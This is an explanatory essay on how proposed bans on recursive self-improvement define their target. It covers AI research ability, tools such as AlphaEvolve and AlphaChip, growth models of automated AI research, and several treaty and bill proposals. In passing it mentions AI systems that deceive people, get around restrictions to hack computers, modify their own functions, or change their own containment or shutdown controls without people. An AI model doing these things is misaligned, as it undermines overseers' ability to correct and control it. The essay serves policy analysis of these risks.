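# Gains in AI Research Ability as the Target of a Ban on Self-Improving AI

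## What separates a gain in AI research ability from any other gain in AI skill?

Some proposals for governing AI would ban recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Such a ban has to define what it forbids. One candidate is any gain in AI research ability, which means how well a model can do the work that produces better AI, from choosing questions to running and interpreting experiments. A gain in this ability can help produce the next improvement in AI, which gains in other skills, such as translation or legal drafting, mostly do not.

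### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build one. They first collect and clean an immense body of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model, which is a network of simple units with adjustable connection strengths, or weights. As the model processes the data, an algorithm adjusts the weights to correct its mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People in the field call this computing power "compute" and usually count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The result is a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any particular task. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples,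 or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning), and they alternate this with tests until the model does what they want. Developing a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Very little of this follows a fixed recipe. Somebody has to decide which data to mix, how to arrange the network and what to reward, usually by comparing the options in smaller training runs. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). According to Anthropic, big new ideas arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude already does a good deal of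 this work. As of May 2026, it had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging into its codebase, while people still chose most of the goals.

A model can affect its successors by supplying data, improving the methods used to build them, or making compute cheaper or more plentiful. Improvement from better algorithms, data and training methods, with compute held fixed, is called software progress.

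### Where the output goes

A model that gets better at predicting the shapes of proteins has made a narrow gain, an improvement in one skill that does little to speed up AI research. Bengio and colleagues note that such models can also predict how proteins interact, find the sites where small molecules bind, and design cyclic peptides, which are small ring-shaped chains of amino acids. Biologists and drug developers use these outputs, but none of them is a training method or a supply of compute for the next frontier model. Bengio and colleagues still count these predictors as general-purpose AI because people can adapt them to many tasks, so the breadth of a model's uses does not determine whether improving it speeds up AI research.

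Better protein prediction could conceivably lead to better AI. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sketches a scenario in which an AI solves protein-structure prediction, orders custom proteins from laboratories, uses them to build molecular machinery, and goes on to make much faster processors. Good protein predictors have existed for several years, but they have not led to such processors. Each later step requires its own invention, and those inventions are harder than the prediction.

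A tool that lays out chips better feeds back into AI development much more directly. AlphaChip, a reinforcement-learning system at Google, arranges the components on the company's AI chips, called TPUs. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that across three generations of TPU, AlphaChip's layouts used less wire on average than the human design team's, and that it handled more of the floorplan each time. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* explains that the company trains its own models on its newest TPUs, so better layouts improve the compute used for the next model.

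The return is slow, though. Engineers must finish the rest of the chip, a factory must make it and a data centre must install it before anything trains on it. The extra compute then goes to models like Gemini, Google's main language model, and a better Gemini doesn't improve AlphaChip unless engineers find a way to use it for that. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to avoid investing in new chips while it had other options, because factories take so long that the rate of return is low. Some investors think the delay can shrink. AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 on the promise of cutting chip design from years to weeks, and had raised $335 million by January 2026, as Peddie reports in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*. Peddie also reports critics' objection that self-improvement has so far worked only for narrow tasks.

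The most direct route is an agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) whose job is to find better ways of training models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes something close to this. Gemini models propose computer programs, automatic evaluators run and score them, and a database keeps the promising ones as starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, a basic operation in Gemini. This made that piece of code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini is the model inside AlphaEvolve, so the system sped up the training of its own main component. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute.

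These gains are small. A 1% saving in training time allows slightly more training or a few more experiments, and its effect on the next version of AlphaEvolve would probably be too small to detect. The saving in researchers' time may matter more, since Google DeepMind says that tuning such code went from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. The skill itself has also grown quickly. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result does not mean that real training would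 run 52 times faster. It does show a large research-ability gain, meaning an improvement that makes a model better at AI research and so able to help produce the next improvement.

### When a gain becomes a loop

A gain is recursive when it raises the rate of further gains of the same kind. The faster matrix multiplication that AlphaEvolve found meets this test only weakly, because it shortens every later training run by about the same 1% and engineers cannot apply it again for a further saving. An improvement in AlphaEvolve's skill at finding such savings meets the test more strongly, because it affects every later search.

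Even a recursive gain can level off. Suppose an improvement of size *g* enables AI systems to find a further improvement of size *kg*, which leads to another of size *k*²*g*, and so on. If *k* is below one, the total approaches *g*/(1 − *k*). With *k* at 0.5, an initial gain of 10% ends up as roughly 20%. If *k* is one or more, each round yields at least as much as the one before it, so the total keeps growing until something else limits it, such as a shortage of chips or a drop in *k* as the easy discoveries run out.

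Yudkowsky takes *k* from reactor physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In the first human-made self-sustaining reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006. The neutron count doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. Without that delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is not arguing by analogy, and a reactor is a poor guide to how AI research behaves, but the example separates two easily confused quantities, how much further improvement each round produces and how long a round takes. The chip tool's rounds take a long time, while the faster matrix multiplication reaches the next training run quickly but produces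 very little further improvement.

In a sense every gain is one-off, since, as Yudkowsky remarks, nobody can invent the steam engine twice. A self-sustaining loop therefore needs a stream of different discoveries, each making the next easier to reach at least as fast as the easy ones run out. The dispute over whether AI research is anywhere near that condition is about measurements.

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that AI had not reached that point. But *k* can be above one even while people still pick the problems and check the results. A ban that applies only to fully autonomous systems could therefore take effect after the growth it was meant to prevent.

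### From Good's machine to Drexler's services

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. His argument depends on the observation that "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities" (reprinted in Yudkowsky), so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

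Later writers have reasonably questioned Good's "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvements might shrink from one generation to the next, which is the case of *k* below one. For choosing a legal target, it matters more that Good assumed a machine that surpasses people at everything but used only its ability to design machines. A machine that outdid every human at designing AI, but was mediocre at poetry, law and protein chemistry, would start the same process. If so, the danger comes from the ability to do AI research rather than from intelligence across the board, and a rule could in principle target that ability alone. Good's argument does not establish whether anyone could build a machine with such uneven abilities.

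Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI can improve AI without the single machine at the centre of Good's account. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks (standard tests of skill), searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of them requires competence at everything. Different tools can take over different tasks, and each speeds up the whole process, so no agent has to rewrite itself. Drexler cited examples from 2017, when researchers used machine learning to search for better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define what the search should cover. He treats the self-rewriting agent as a possible product of advanced AI research, and one that is harder to build than these tools.

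Drexler also made a distinction similar to the one between narrow and recursive gains. He wrote that applications "stand outside the inner loop of basic-technology improvement". A translation system, for example, might contain vast knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering and still only translate. Chip design is inside the loop because it is one of the research tasks.

Drexler's account creates two difficulties for anyone drafting a ban. A law against AI that modifies itself would miss most of what Drexler describes, since one fixed system can build another. And if research ability is spread over many tools, a limit on what any single model can do might not limit what they can do together. In practice, research ability is now somewhat less spread out than Drexler describes. Much of the work at Anthropic runs through general models from one family, which write code, propose experiments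 and review each other's changes, and which the public also uses for ordinary tasks. That gives a regulator fewer things to test. It also means that the same model does both translation and AI research, which Drexler could keep in separate systems.

### What a rule could restrict

A rule against recursive self-improvement could target what a model can do, what people use it for, what goes into it, or what results. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training code shows how much these targets differ.

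A research-ability limit would forbid a developer to build a model that exceeds a set level of skill at AI research, whether or not anyone used it for that work. A use restriction would allow the model to have the skill but forbid Google, for example, to use that skill to develop Gemini. A rule on inputs would apply earlier, for example through a compute cap (a legal limit on the compute for a training run or a kind of work) or by keeping certain data out of training. Bengio and colleagues note that pre-training is particularly sensitive to policies on compute and data because it needs so much of both. A rule on results would permit all of this but might forbid a new model that surpasses its predecessor by more than a set margin, or require a halt when software progress exceeds a set pace. Bills and treaty drafts can combine these rules, and it may be unclear which kind a single clause imposes.

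Research ability may be a more principled target than the other three. Good's argument depends on one skill, the ability to design better machines, and a ban aimed at that skill would still allow gains in others, such as protein prediction. However, cheaper chips also speed up AI self-improvement without making any model a better researcher, and a model highly skilled at AI research contributes nothing to the next one if nobody uses it for that research.

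The other question is whether AI research ability can be told apart from general capability, meaning what a model's scores across many unrelated tests have in common. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system gives some reason to doubt that it can. *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company was regularly using the system to help design its next TPUs. The system had also improved a program that corrects DNA-sequencing errors, reducing mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%, and raised the share of cases in which a model of an electricity grid found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. Anthropic expects the skills of a system that could automate AI research to transfer to the rest of science. A restriction on use could distinguish TPU design from power-grid work by task, but a limit on ability would have to be based on a difference in the model itself.

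## What do current proposals to ban self-improving AI prohibit?

As of early December 2026, at least nine proposals would ban, cap or regulate self-improving AI, or ban the superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) it might produce. They include a draft treaty, bills in Washington, London and Sacramento, and a statement from an advocacy group. None of them is law. Only the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would make it illegal for a model to have AI research ability, which it treats as one of six forbidden traits. The others mostly restrict AI research, the use of AI in that research, or superintelligence itself.

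One example helps distinguish the proposals. A researcher at a leading lab devises a new training method, and a coding agent writes 80% of the code for it. The method works, and the lab uses it on its next model. Anthropic already operates roughly like this, with Claude writing most of the code while people choose most of the goals. Banning this would change daily work at Anthropic and probably at its competitors. If a ban allows it, the drafters must define some other point at which self-improvement begins.

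### A treaty against the research itself

The broadest text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that wants an international halt to the pursuit of superintelligence. *Article VIII* of the draft lists five kinds of "Restricted Research":

- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
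- training methods that work across scattered machines or on consumer hardware
- research into kinds of AI other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Better training methods and better chips make the most advanced AI more capable. The article also targets research that would make the treaty hard to enforce. This probably explains the entry on scattered and consumer hardware, because inspectors can monitor a few large data centres far more easily than thousands of home computers. The entry on other kinds of AI covers unexpected developments. A note to the draft gives the example of AlphaGo, a leading system in 2016, whose development does not fit today's sequence of pre-training and post-training.

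Nothing on the list depends on whether a person or an AI does the work. The new training method in the example would be Restricted Research even if the researcher had written every line of code. The treaty would stop the self-improvement loop by stopping progress in the methods, including progress made by humans, so in this respect it is not specifically a ban on self-improvement.

It is less clear whether the lab would have to abandon the method. The draft leaves that decision to an international agency, the ISIA, whose Research Controls division would classify all restricted research as either Controlled or Banned. Governments would have to monitor Controlled research and let the division review it. They could not carry out Banned research and would have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. The draft also prohibits anyone from helping with Banned research, including by funding,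 hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, which would raise free-speech questions in the United States. The article does not put any of the five kinds of research in either class, so a lab with an idea for a better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights, could not tell from the text whether the idea was Controlled or Banned.

The division could also change the definitions and move the line between the two classes if conditions changed or if researchers, organisations or governments asked. The draft's notes cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as a precedent. It followed the 1946 act and made room for a civilian nuclear industry, which meant letting private companies see some restricted data. MIRI's draft would let an agency make similar changes without a new treaty. This is sensible in a field where methods change every few months, but governments would be agreeing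 to a ban without yet knowing what it would cover.

The definitions in *Article II* determine which gains in research ability the treaty would restrict. They include network designs, optimisers, data curation, data generation, training algorithms and post-training among the "methods used to create frontier models", but exclude anything that does not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. Engineers could, for example, make the program that AlphaEvolve wraps around Gemini much better at finding training improvements without changing Gemini's weights. As written, the treaty would not restrict this gain in research ability, but it would restrict using the program's discoveries to train the next Gemini.

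The draft also applies regardless of which capability improves. A training method that made a frontier model better only at translation would be treated the same as one that made it better at AI research. The draft defines "methods used to create frontier models" but not "frontier model", so it is unclear whether a better protein predictor would count. A further clause makes the treaty easier to enforce by presuming that any developer who exceeds the draft's separate training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent.

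### "No AIs improving AIs"

The campaign group ControlAI proposed a narrower rule, "No AIs improving AIs", in *A Narrow Path*, its 2024 plan for preventing superintelligence for twenty years. The rule would forbid AIs to play a major role in improving other AIs, but people could still do AI research by hand. That is the main difference from MIRI's treaty, which would restrict the same discovery whether a person or an AI made it.

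Taken literally, such a rule could cover nearly all software, because programmers use compilers, spreadsheets and search engines to build AI. ControlAI's notion of "found systems" narrows it to software that an optimisation process has arrived at, rather than software written by hand. This includes neural networks, because an algorithm searches for their weights, but excludes compilers, even if they greatly speed up training. The distinction reflects the worry that nobody fully understands the system doing the improving.

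The coding agent in the example is a found system, and so is the model that the new method will train. Whether the work is prohibited then depends on what counts as a "major" role. If the regulator counts lines, an agent that writes 80% of the code has a major role. If the regulator asks where the idea came from, the person has the major role and the agent mainly carried out the idea. The regulator could also ask whether the lab could have managed without the agent. An agent that wrote 80% of the code might have saved the researcher two weeks, or it might have made possible a method that emerged from hundreds of trial runs that no human team could have set up and read.

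A strict reading of the rule would be very costly. Developers use models to write code, to write training examples for other models, and to grade those models' answers, and all of this work would stop until labs had hired enough people to do it by hand. But the rule is too weak if it is read loosely, because a lab could let AI systems do everything and have an employee sign off on each idea.

The plan's wording partly answers the objection that the rule is too burdensome, because "major" exempts small conveniences and "found systems" exempts ordinary software. Slower AI research is also not a loss under a plan meant to hold off superintelligence for two decades. To the objection that the rule is too weak, ControlAI can reply that the plan would also prohibit AIs that can break out of their environment and require licenses for large training runs. These answers are reasonable to someone who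 already shares the aim, but they do not settle when a role becomes major, and every reading that makes the rule less burdensome also makes it easier to evade. A regulator would probably have to publish a list of permitted and forbidden tasks and revise it often.

### The Sanders–Casar bill and AI already in use

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only proposal that names the ability to do AI research, but its central provision concerns superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), defined this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also included AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill itself followed on 23 September. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence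 ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, a higher bar than matching it in many.

A second provision would pause work on "advanced" AI, which, according to Stan, means any system that took 10^25 or more operations to train. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing anything to the public. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI. The penalties would be up to 20 years in prison for individuals and, for companies, what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

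A third provision, on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", covers research ability. Del Schlangen examined it in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November 2026. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others mentioned by the sponsors include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, hacking into computers and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of these characteristics, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it. Stan, working from the official section-by-section summary, treats self-modification as a warning sign, which sounds like a matter for monitoring, but the bill's wording, as Schlangen reports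 it, prohibits any system that can modify itself in this way.

The bill is a pure limit on research ability. The lab in the example would still be breaking the law if it deleted the new training method, because the offence is having an agent capable of developing such methods. A university that kept a copy of the agent for teaching would also be breaking the law, since the bill covers possession.

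Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would therefore outlaw AI already in use, and his best evidence comes from the sponsors. They said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the listed traits. Schlangen also cites METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen concedes that people could argue over whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

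The example shows how much the two verbs differ. Suppose that writing code takes up a share *c* of a project's time, and that the agent does 80% of the coding instantly and without mistakes. The project then takes 1 − 0.8*c* of its former time. It runs 1.25 times as fast if coding was a quarter of the work, about 1.7 times as fast if coding was half, and five times as fast only if coding was all of it. So an agent that writes 80% of the code may speed up research by a quarter, which few people would call great, even though it has automated most of one stage of the research. Whether that is enough depends on whether "automate the process" means the whole process or any substantial part of it. If it means the whole, today's models fall short as long as people still set the goals and judge the results.

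A court might well prefer the narrower reading, since a press release is not a statute, but a company that could lose its charter or an engineer who could go to prison would not want to rely on that. Schlangen points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer who suspected that a model might qualify and carried on would be taking a serious risk. The charge is largely right about the bill's wording. It is a weaker objection to the bill's purpose, because Sanders complained that companies were making their products "even more advanced" while admitting that they were losing control. Someone who thinks current models are already too good at AI research will not mind a bill that covers them. The wording is mainly a problem for Casar's assurance that much of AI would carry on, since the general models that automate research are the same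 ones that people use for everything else.

The bill, S. 5493, has been introduced in the Senate but has gone no further. It will lapse when the next Congress meets in January 2027 unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Even groups that worry about superintelligence have been cautious about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

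### Bans on the loop and bans on its end point

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would explicitly ban models that recursively self-improve, as well as models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity, unlike the permanent ban on superintelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) takes these details of Khanna's bill from CNBC's account of a summary he had shared. At the end of September, Khanna was still planning to introduce the bill.

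The agency would concentrate on four developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license training and deployment, regulate the advanced chips the labs use, and place independent auditors inside every frontier lab. Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment would face criminal penalties. So would those who deploy an unauthorised system, but only if they do so knowingly, which is a much more lenient standard than recklessness.

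The ban would probably not stop the lab in the example if "recursively self-improve" describes something a model does to itself. The coding agent, much like the fixed tools in Drexler's account, helped a person with a method that will train a different model, and did not alter its own weights. If Khanna's text instead treats the whole lab as the self-improving system, with each Claude or Gemini helping to build the next, the ban would clearly cover the example. The published summary fits both readings. Under either one, the lab would need a licence before it trained its next model, so the agency could refuse to license that model even if the ban did not cover the method.

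The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, also wants to restrict the loop, but does not propose a particular statute. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) urges countries to press companies to limit "the use of recursive self improvement" at once, until research has made it safe. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had demanded this earlier in the month. Brakel, the institute's policy director, took up the demand on 28 September in response to a call by heads of state for international control of frontier models. The statement also asks governments to invest in hardware verification to help them check compliance with a future agreement between China and the United States. It does not define recursive self-improvement. It asks for limits on use, not on what models can do, so a lab could comply while holding a model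 that is very good at AI research. It is unclear what the lab in the example would have to change, because "limit" might mean using no coding agents on training code, using fewer of them, or supervising them more closely.

In early September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a bill from British lawmakers, like the American one, seeks to ban superintelligent AI. A ban on superintelligence alone restricts only the outcome. The lab in the example could keep its agent and its method, and speed up its research as much as it liked, provided that no model became superintelligent. This has the advantage of leaving useful research alone. But if the loop is fast, a permitted model might be only a few months of automated work away from a forbidden one, and the regulator would have to notice in time.

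### California's recommendations and bills

On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom released AI safety recommendations that grew out of a September executive order. They would require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. They would also allow caps on the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes as an AI model designing its own replacement without human input.

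Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, welcomed the report as including a ban on recursive self-improvement, but a power to impose a cap is not necessarily a ban. The state could set the cap at zero, which would be a ban, but it could also set it too high to affect any company, or never use the power. The definition limits the power further. In the example, the lab falls outside the cap because a person had the idea, which counts as human input however much of the code the agent wrote. The lab would also fall outside it if the agent had proposed fifty ideas and the researcher had picked one. Anthropic's definition requires full autonomy, so it excludes both cases too.

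Newsom leaves office in January, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action on the recommendations. Legislators already introduced more than a dozen AI bills on 7 December, the first day of the new session (Focal News, *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills*, 2026). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight, safety standards and plans for emergency shutdown. The moratorium appears to be SB 11, which Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *RTFB*, a commentary on two of the other bills, as the one that would impose an outright moratorium.

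A moratorium on "self-improving AI" has the same ambiguity as Khanna's bill. An agency that issues licences can allow the lab's project in the example and stop a more automated one, but under an outright moratorium the definition alone determines what is banned. If "self-improving" covers any AI that contributes to its successor, the lab would have to stop using its agent on training code from the first day. If it covers only a system that redesigns itself without people, the lab would not have to change anything.

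AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, is milder. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it, with the Speaker of the Assembly, Robert Rivas, as co-author. It would revise SB 53, the state's law on transparency in frontier AI, and would apply to models above 10^25 FLOP. The bill defines recursive self-improvement and treats it as a catastrophic risk. According to Mowshowitz, developers would have to publish a safety framework and report their risks. The bill would also embed evaluators in the companies, strengthen enforcement and create an emergency shutdown procedure. None of these measures prohibits self-improvement. In the example, the lab could keep using its agent, but it might have to explain how it was managing the risk, and an on-site evaluator could check whether the explanation was true.

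Embedded evaluators may be more useful than they sound, because any of the stricter rules would require someone to measure what share of AI research a lab's models were doing and how much faster the work was going, and the evaluators are well placed to collect those facts. AB 1 also has stronger backing than most of the other proposals. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a co-sponsor of both AB 1 and SB 27, a more aggressive companion bill that would limit how much compute companies use for AI research. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also spoken in favour. Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1 but expects its technical problems to need fixing. All of these bills were introduced on 7 December.

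### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it would restrict | Target | Agent writes 80% of the code for a person's idea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI treaty draft | Draft by a nonprofit | Five kinds of AI and chip research | Research, by people or AI | Restricted, and an agency decides whether to ban it |
| *A Narrow Path* | Policy plan | AIs with a major role in improving AIs | Use | Depends on the meaning of "major" |
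| Sanders–Casar bill | Introduced in September | Superintelligence, six precursor traits and, for a time, work on models above 10^25 operations | Ability and outcome | The agent itself may be illegal |
| Khanna bill | Planned, as of late September | Models that recursively self-improve or change their own controls, until an agency approves | Use | Probably allowed, but the next model needs a licence |
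| UK bill | Before lawmakers, as of September | Superintelligent AI | Outcome | Allowed |
| Future of Life Institute | Public statement | Use of recursive self-improvement until it is safe | Use | Unclear, since the term has no definition |
| Newsom recommendations | Published in November | Development and use of AI that designs its successor without human input, up to a cap | Ability and use | Outside the cap |
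| SB 11 | Introduced on 7 December | Self-improving AI, under a moratorium | Depends on its definition | Depends on its definition |
| AB 1 | Introduced on 7 December | No ban, but duties to manage and report the risk | Risk from self-improvement | Allowed, under inspection |

The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to singling out research ability, but it sets a level rather than limiting gains. This leaves open which baseline to measure against. Suppose that each new model lets a lab do research 20% faster than the previous model did. After five models, the lab works about 2.5 times as fast as it did at the start (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). The fifth model greatly accelerates research compared with researchers who have no AI, but no model in the series does so compared with what the lab was using the month before. A rule that limited gains could forbid one large jump while permitting the same total gain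 in small steps.

The bill's other provisions also make it much less selective. The pause would apply to a model trained only on proteins, with no skill at AI research, if the training took 10^25 operations. It would not apply to a smaller model that was unusually good at AI research, although the ban on precursor traits would.

Casar has since proposed a narrower bill. In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. When asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the September bill. According to Schlangen, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears once in that bill and is never defined, so the closest thing to a definition is the clause on automating or greatly accelerating AI research. If the sponsors reuse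 that clause, the skinny bill will limit models' research ability, and its drafters will have to decide how much of the research a model may be able to do.

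## Why might automated AI research feed on itself?

How much AI research a law should let AI systems do depends partly on what would happen if they did most of it. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do most or all of the work that people do now, would probably be much faster than human research. It might keep getting faster, because each improvement would give the labs better AI researchers, or it might slow down again as the easy discoveries ran out. Economists have long studied the same question in farming, medicine and chip-making, and several have now adapted their models to AI.

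### The growth model

Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *K* the total research effort put into it so far. In the simplest version of the model, *A* = *K*^*r*. The exponent *r*, called the returns to research, is the number of times quality doubles each time total effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort quadruples the quality. If *r* is 0.5, the effort has to quadruple for the quality to double.

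While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as labs can hire. Suppose instead that AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, and that software quality, *A*, doubles when the same chips can run twice as many equally skilled AI researchers. The amount of research done each month is then proportional to *A*. If *A* doubles *r* times whenever cumulative research, *K*, doubles, then doubling *A* requires multiplying *K* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of *A* therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

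Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, keeps a constant pace if it is exactly 1, and slows down if it is below 1. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers do the work, so it takes about 0.89 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.69 times as much research, so it takes about 1.35 times as long even with twice as many researchers.

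These ratios compound. Suppose the first doubling takes six months, roughly the pace of software progress estimated in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research nonprofit Forethought. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, then take 3.1 years if *r* is 1.2, 5 years if it is 1, and almost 27 years if it is 0.7. The threshold is 1, as it is for *k*, the size of each improvement relative to the one that led to it. But if *k* is below 1, the total gain approaches a limit, whereas if *r* is below 1, software keeps improving, though more and more slowly.

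*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller version of the model with two parameters, λ and β. Doubling research effort at a given moment multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, and λ is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this version, *r* is λ/β, and each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before, so λ changes how sharply progress speeds up or slows down but does not move the threshold.

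Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research, Chan and colleagues arrive at a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which means each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. This is probably too fast, because a λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers overnight would more than double the pace, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a λ of 0.6. With that value and the same *r*, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about three years. Forethought then halves λ to 0.3, because researchers' thinking is only one of the inputs to research. With that λ and an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last,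 so progress accelerates much more gradually.

### What the model leaves out

Taken literally, an *r* of 1.2 and a first doubling of six months imply infinitely many doublings within about four and a half years. That is impossible, because training a frontier model can take three months or more, researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and computers eventually run into physical limits. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must fall below 1 at some point. At best, the model describes a period of acceleration, and what matters for policy is how far AI gets before that period ends.

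The model also treats better AI as equivalent to more AI. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore tracks both the share of research tasks that AI can do at all and its efficiency, meaning how much research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. Each has its own version of *r*, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If AI only learns to do more tasks, the same compute has to cover a wider range of work, and the automated workforce does not grow.

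A shortage of data could also slow the loop. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress past 2028, according to estimates that Chan and colleagues cite. AI research is better placed than most fields to get around this, because an agent can change some training code, quickly test whether the result is better, and learn from the attempt. An experiment in biology may take weeks and give a noisier result.

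### Estimates of *r*

On a steady trend, *r* is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that each year AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient and staff numbers at frontier labs grow about 2.4-fold, which gives an *r* of 1.07. Both growth rates are hard to measure.

Computer chess has the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, estimate how much playing strength each update adds. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It compared the result with the number of tests the developers had run and found an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is just below the threshold, though the uncertainty includes values above it. Because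 tests use compute, the estimate doesn't show what more programmers could achieve without more compute.

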